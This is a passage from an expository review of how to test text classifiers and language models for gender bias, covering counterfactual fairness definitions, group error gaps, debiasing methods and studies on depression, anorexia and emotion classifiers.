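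| Who answered | Original text | Gender swapped | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 89.6% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.5% | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.7% | 79.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 82.8% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 70.1% | 69.8% | 65.9% |

The physicians' steady answers are good evidence that the edits did not change the correct answer, but they do not show what the models reacted to. Swapping the gender and removing it lowered accuracy by similar amounts, and by 23 points in both cases for DeepSeek. A model that treated men and women differently would probably change less when the gender was removed than when it was swapped. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of edited text, so a general reaction to rewriting explains the pattern at least as well as a reaction to gender does. The comparison with physicians is therefore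 weak evidence of gender bias, but it is still a sound test of reliability, because a triage tool that changes its advice after a trivial edit is faulty whatever the cause.

Texts that mention two people give stronger evidence of a gender effect. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs* (2026), language models chose between decisions that put different values first, each attached to a role that could be male or female. On average, the models changed their choice most often when the man and the woman traded roles, and less often when genders were added to a version without them. Trading roles keeps the gender words and the length of the text the same, so neither added text nor an unusual word can explain the changed choices.

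A tester can use this design on any post about a dispute between a man and a woman. "My brother shouted at my sister" becomes "my sister shouted at my brother", and the classifier's score should stay the same if the label does not depend on gender. The swap also changes the word order, so a fully controlled test would also exchange two people of the same gender, such as "my cousin" and "my neighbour", and check that the score changes less.

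## What a passed test says about fairness to men and women who post

Passing even a well-controlled test shows only how the classifier handles pairs of edited posts, and the posts that men and women write on a real site differ in more than their gender words. Whether the classifier is fair to them also depends on the definition of fairness.

### Fairness to one person and fairness between groups

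Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the idea behind the test a formal definition. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a),

where Ŷ is the prediction, A is the person's gender, X is everything else on record about them, and A←a′ stands for the imagined world in which their gender is a′. Calculating the right-hand side takes a causal model, a list of what influences what. The analyst first uses the person's record to estimate the background factors that nobody observed. The analyst then changes the gender and recalculates everything that gender influences, including the prediction.

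A gender-word test changes the gender word and leaves the rest of the post as it was, even if a man would have written something else. Garg and colleagues use a narrower version of counterfactual fairness, called counterfactual token fairness, which only limits the shift |f(x) − f(x′)| when one identity word replaces another.

A classifier can meet one of the two definitions and fail the other. Suppose the number of posts about crying a user writes in a month equals the user's level of depression, plus 2 if the user is a woman. A woman with five such posts is at level 3, and a man with five is at level 5. A classifier that counts the posts gives both a 5. It passes the gender-word test because it ignores the gender word, but it rates every woman two points too high. A classifier that subtracts 2 for women scores both people correctly. It is fair by Kusner and colleagues' definition, since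 the same woman, had she been a man, would have written three posts and still scored 3. But it fails the gender-word test, because changing "woman" to "man" above the same five posts raises the score from 3 to 5.

Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour and never records race will overcharge people of that race. Including race in a simple linear model removes the unfairness.

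The fuller definition requires the true causal model, which nobody knows. The crying example included the "plus 2", but no dataset of posts comes with such a number. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that somebody has to choose which imagined worlds to consider and how close they are to the actual one. The token version doesn't require that choice, but it supports a smaller claim.

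The group error gap is the difference between a classifier's error rates on texts by, or about, different groups, and it can be measured without imagining counterfactual worlds. Equalized odds, also called equality of odds, requires the gap to be zero for both missed cases and false alarms. Checking this takes real posts, correct labels and each writer's gender, which a tester often lacks. A third standard, demographic parity, requires only that every group receives the label at the same rate. These standards are easy to confuse. Bauer and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness in Kusner and colleagues' words but give the formula for demographic parity.

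### Passing one test and failing the other

Garg and colleagues argue that a classifier can meet either standard without meeting the other. They consider two identity words that never appear in the same contexts. A classifier could be right in every context that occurs in the data and wrong in every context that only an edit would create. Or it could treat both versions of every pair alike but be right only in the contexts where one of the two words occurs.

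In an invented example, a site has 100 depressed women and 100 depressed men, all of whom state their gender. Seventy of the women write about crying and 30 about punishing exercise, and for the men the numbers are reversed. Nobody else writes such posts, so neither of the classifiers below raises a false alarm.

| What the classifier flags | Depressed women caught | Depressed men caught | Labels that change when the gender word is swapped |
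|---|---|---|---|
| Every post about crying | 70% | 30% | None |
| Women's posts about crying and men's about exercise | 70% | 70% | All |

The classifier in the top row passes the gender-word test perfectly but misses 70 of the men. The classifier in the bottom row has no group error gap, but a man who writes about crying gets no help, while a woman who writes the same words gets help. A tester who cares about both kinds of failure has to run the gender-word test and also compare error rates between the groups.

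### How a developer can produce a zero shift

A classifier may also pass because its developer trained it to. Garg and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. They used 35 identity words in training and held out 12 others to test whether the training also worked for words it hadn't included.

- Blindness gives every listed word the same placeholder.
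- Counterfactual augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments, each with the label of its original.
- Counterfactual logit pairing is the penalty on differences in log-odds. For each comment x, it adds λ × |g(x) − g(x′)| to the training error, where g is the log-odds of toxicity, x′ is a randomly swapped version and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Garg and colleagues then measured the average shift on harmless comments from another forum, along with the error gap between comments that mention different groups.

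| Training method | Shift, 35 trained words | Shift, 12 held-out words | Error gap, harmless comments | Error gap, toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Weak penalty (λ = 0.05) | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Strong penalty (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

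Blindness barely reduces the shift in score for words outside its list. The strong penalty removed 99% of the shift for the trained words but 16% for the held-out ones. A developer who put "woman" and "man" on such a list could therefore report a shift of zero while "28F" or "my husband" still moved the score. A shift of zero is convincing only when it is measured on gender markers that the developer did not train on.

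Both methods that brought the shift close to zero halved the error gap on harmless comments, which helped the groups that the original classifier wrongly flagged. But they widened the gap on toxic comments by more than a third, so whether the classifier caught abuse depended more on which group was targeted. Only the weak penalty improved all four figures, and it left half of the shift in place. Swapped copies had the smallest effect on the trained words, and they increased the shift on harmless template sentences from 0.180 to 0.226.

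A classifier can also pass because the test tried too few edits. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, changes several identity words in a text at once, in every combination, while earlier tests changed only one. This flips the classifier's label more often, but some of those flips are not faults. In one example, "He is a polite white man" becomes "She is a rude black woman", and a sentiment classifier ought to react to "rude".

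The Dutch hate speech study found a similar trade-off between harmless and toxic texts. After Bauer and colleagues retrained their classifier on swapped posts, the average difference between versions, over all identities, fell from 0.36 to 0.011 or less on harmless template sentences but rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32 on toxic ones. The difference on toxic sentences rose for every kind of identity except skin colour.

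The low starting figure on toxic sentences may make the original classifier look better than it is. That classifier caught 91% of the posts labelled "offensive" in the ordinary test data, but only 63% of the posts it called offensive deserved the label. A classifier that flags so many posts will flag most toxic sentences whichever group they mention, so it looks consistent. After retraining, it caught about 80% of the offensive posts, and 76% to 79% of the posts it flagged deserved the label. With fewer flags overall, changing the identity word could more often change whether a toxic sentence was flagged. This explanation is only a guess, and Bauer and colleagues call for more research on the cause.

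The gap between groups still narrowed. The difference in how often sentences about different groups were labelled toxic fell from 0.38 to between 0.06 and 0.18, and the equality-of-odds difference fell from 0.53 to between 0.11 and 0.36. A developer who reported only these figures would have missed that the classifier got worse on toxic sentences. All of these numbers also concern the groups that a text mentions, so they don't measure how the classifier treats the men and women who write the texts.

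### How posts differ without a gender word

Men and women differ in how often they use certain words that no tester would put on a list of gender words. For *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2014) collected 9.2 million tweets that 14,464 American users posted in the first half of 2011. They inferred each user's gender from their first name and trained a classifier like the one in the crying example, with one weight for each of the 10,000 most frequent words. It correctly identified the gender of 88% of new users.

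Women used more pronouns, emoticons, emotion words such as "sad" and "love", and expressions like "omg", "lol" and "coooooool". Men swore more and used "nah" and "ain't" more often. Most family words, including "husband" and "mom", were associated with women, while "wife" and "bro" were associated with men. An abuse filter that relies on swear words, or a depression screen that relies on "sad", will therefore treat the two groups differently on average even if it gives "woman" and "man" no weight.

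These findings describe whole Twitter accounts as they were fifteen years ago. The sample averages about 640 tweets per user, so a single post reveals much less. Bamman and colleagues also warn against reading the lists as two fixed ways of writing. When they grouped users by vocabulary, they found many styles, and some groups made up mostly of one gender used words typical of the other. They cite a study of blogs in which the differences between men and women disappeared once the researchers compared diaries with diaries and link collections with link collections. But women wrote more of the diaries, so a classifier that makes more mistakes on diaries would still make more of them on women's writing.

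### Emotions that classifiers miss in men's posts

The best evidence on error rates by the writer's gender comes from TalkLife, a site where people post about how they feel and tag each post with a mood. In January 2026 Smirnov and colleagues published an analysis of 1.7 million of these posts by 146,883 users who had given their gender as male or female. Because the writers labeled their own posts, outside readers' stereotypes could not affect the labels. Smirnov and colleagues separately counted how often a classifier called a negative post positive or the reverse, and how often it called an emotional post neutral.

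Smirnov and colleagues had registered their plan in advance for nine conventional classifiers, some based on word lists and some on neural networks. In all 18 combinations of classifier and sentiment (positive or negative), the classifiers confused positive with negative significantly more often in men's posts than in women's. Error rates were also significantly higher for men in 43 of 45 combinations of classifier and emotion, and in 115 of 144 combinations of classifier and mood tag. No combination had a significantly higher error rate for women. Nine language models showed the same pattern, but they were not in the registered plan, and Smirnov and colleagues treat those results as exploratory.

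The language models' prompt contained only the post. Some posts presumably mention the writer's gender, so gender words could account for part of the gap. But a swap test would miss any part that comes from other words.

To show what the gap can do to research, Smirnov and colleagues imagine two groups in which the same share of people, f, express an emotion. If the classifier misses a share e of the women's posts and e + Δ of the men's, then a comparison of the two groups will show a false relative difference of

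k̂ = f(1 − e) / f(1 − (e + Δ)) − 1 = (1 − e) / (1 − (e + Δ)) − 1.

If the error rates were 20% for women and 28% for men, k̂ would be 0.80/0.72 − 1, or 11%. In the TalkLife data, k̂ exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of classifier and mood tag, and its maximum was about 50%. Averaged over the classifiers, it was largest for "excited" (24%), "furious" (17%) and "lonely" (16%), and was 4% for "annoyed". For comparison, Smirnov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that expressions of anxiety in Spain rose by 20% after the election of a prime minister.

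The formula gives the worst case, because it compares a group of only women with a group of only men. If one group is 60% women and the other 40%, the same error rates produce a false difference of only about 2%. The formula also leaves out posts that the classifier wrongly counts as expressing the emotion. So the 48% shows that a large distortion is possible, but researchers would rarely see one that large.

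The cause of the gap is unclear, but human readers show it too. In a set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, readers guessed the emotion wrong 27.8% of the time for male writers and 23.6% for female writers. If readers like these labelled the training data, the classifiers could have learned the same mistakes. Alternatively, men may put less of the emotion into words, in which case even a perfect reader would do worse on their posts.

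### Anorexia and depression

Health screens don't always work worse for the same gender. Solans Noguero, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa*, trained classifiers on the Spanish tweets of 177 users with signs of anorexia and 326 others. The classifiers missed 8.2% of the women with signs of anorexia and 0.5% of the men.

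The sixteenfold ratio is unreliable because it depends on so few people. There were 127 women and 50 men with signs of anorexia, so the rates correspond to about ten missed women and less than one missed man. A single missed man would have made the male rate 2%. It is safer to say that most of the classifiers missed women about twice as often as men. The gender labels are also uncertain, because a program guessed them from users' names, profile descriptions and pictures with about 84% accuracy.

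Women made up 72% of the positive cases, so a shortage of data on them can't explain the gap. Training a separate classifier for each gender widened the gap, by up to 500% for one type of network, apparently because the women's classifier could no longer learn from men's tweets. Standard methods for reducing bias narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Four of the five experts who labelled the users were also more accurate on the men.

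In depression classifiers, the gap between men and women also depends on race. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, trained classifiers on two collections of Twitter users, half of whom had said they had been diagnosed with depression. On the larger collection, the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.84 for white women and 0.83 for white men, but 0.91 for women of colour and 0.45 for men of colour. A comparison of white users alone would have found almost no gender gap. On the smaller collection, women of colour had the worst score, 0.41, while men of colour scored 0.76.

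These groups are small, and Aguirre and colleagues inferred gender and race from the tweets themselves, so the exact figures are uncertain. When they balanced the larger collection between the groups, the score for men of colour rose only from 0.45 to 0.48, and the gap shrank mainly because the other scores fell.

One likely source of such gaps is the word "I", which looks neutral. Earlier research had found that depressed people use "I" and other first-person pronouns more often, and classifiers use this as evidence of depression. Aguirre and colleagues found that this pattern was absent among people of colour in the smaller collection and among men of colour in the larger one. Women also tended to use these pronouns more than men, whether or not they were depressed, so a classifier that gives weight to "I" would tend to score women higher.

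### Whether gender can be changed on its own

The idea of changing only a person's gender is older than text classifiers, and some scholars object to it. In an audit study, researchers send out job applicants or résumés that match except for a signal of race or sex, and count the replies. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that many people regard such studies as the gold standard for detecting discrimination, and that fairness criteria for algorithms rest on the same causal idea.

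Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this notion misdescribes what the studies find. Her main subject is race, but she gives an example about sex, in which a man and a woman apply for jobs with identical résumés and in identical skirts. A skirt means something different on each of them, so the candidates differ in more than their sex. If the man gets fewer offers, whether that is discrimination depends on what people think employers may fairly expect, given how society expects men and women to dress. The same happens in a post. "Wore a skirt to work today, everyone stared" describes a minor embarrassment after "I am a woman" and perhaps something much bigger after "I am a man".

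Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the objection at causal models like those Kusner and colleagues use. These models treat sex as a trait that produces separate effects, and they assume that an analyst can change one link and leave the others intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex to religion. Belief in the Pope's authority is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, not an effect of being Catholic, so it makes little sense to ask about the effect of "Catholic" without that belief. In the same way, they argue that patterns such as which subjects men and women choose are part of what sex means in society.

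If they are right, an analyst cannot treat the "plus 2" in the crying example as a side effect separate from being a woman. This is a serious problem for the fuller definition, which depends on separating gender from its effects, but less of a problem for a narrow practical claim, such as that a classifier overestimates depression in women by two points. An analyst can check that claim with only a sample of women and men whose correct diagnoses are known.

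Garg and colleagues reply that their edits change words in a text, not anyone's identity. This is a sound defence of the measurement, because a classifier receives a string of characters. A tester can replace "woman" with "man" in that string, observe the score and repeat the experiment exactly, without having to imagine the same person with another gender.

If the edit changes only words, a passed test can show that the classifier ignores the word "woman", but not that it is fair to women. Showing fairness takes other evidence, such as error rates on posts that women wrote.

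The reply also doesn't guarantee that everything else in the text stays equal. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) extend their objection to experiments that change only what a decision-maker perceives. They argue that perceiving someone's race often includes beliefs about other things that matter to the decision, such as income, so the two can't be separated. Something similar holds for a neural network. The effect of "cried in the car" can depend on the gender stated before it, even though the edit leaves those words unchanged.

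Finally, the reply doesn't settle which shifts are unfair. Kohler-Hausmann calls audit studies important and valuable, but she thinks they persuade because most people already agree that the applicants deserve equal treatment. Garg and colleagues rely on a similar judgement when they exclude asymmetric pairs, and they acknowledge that deciding which pairs deserve the same score raises difficult ethical questions. Most people would probably agree that a man and a woman who post about crying in the car should get the same offer of help, so a shift there is good evidence of unfair treatment. They might not agree about the post about the skirt, and measuring the shift can't resolve that disagreement.
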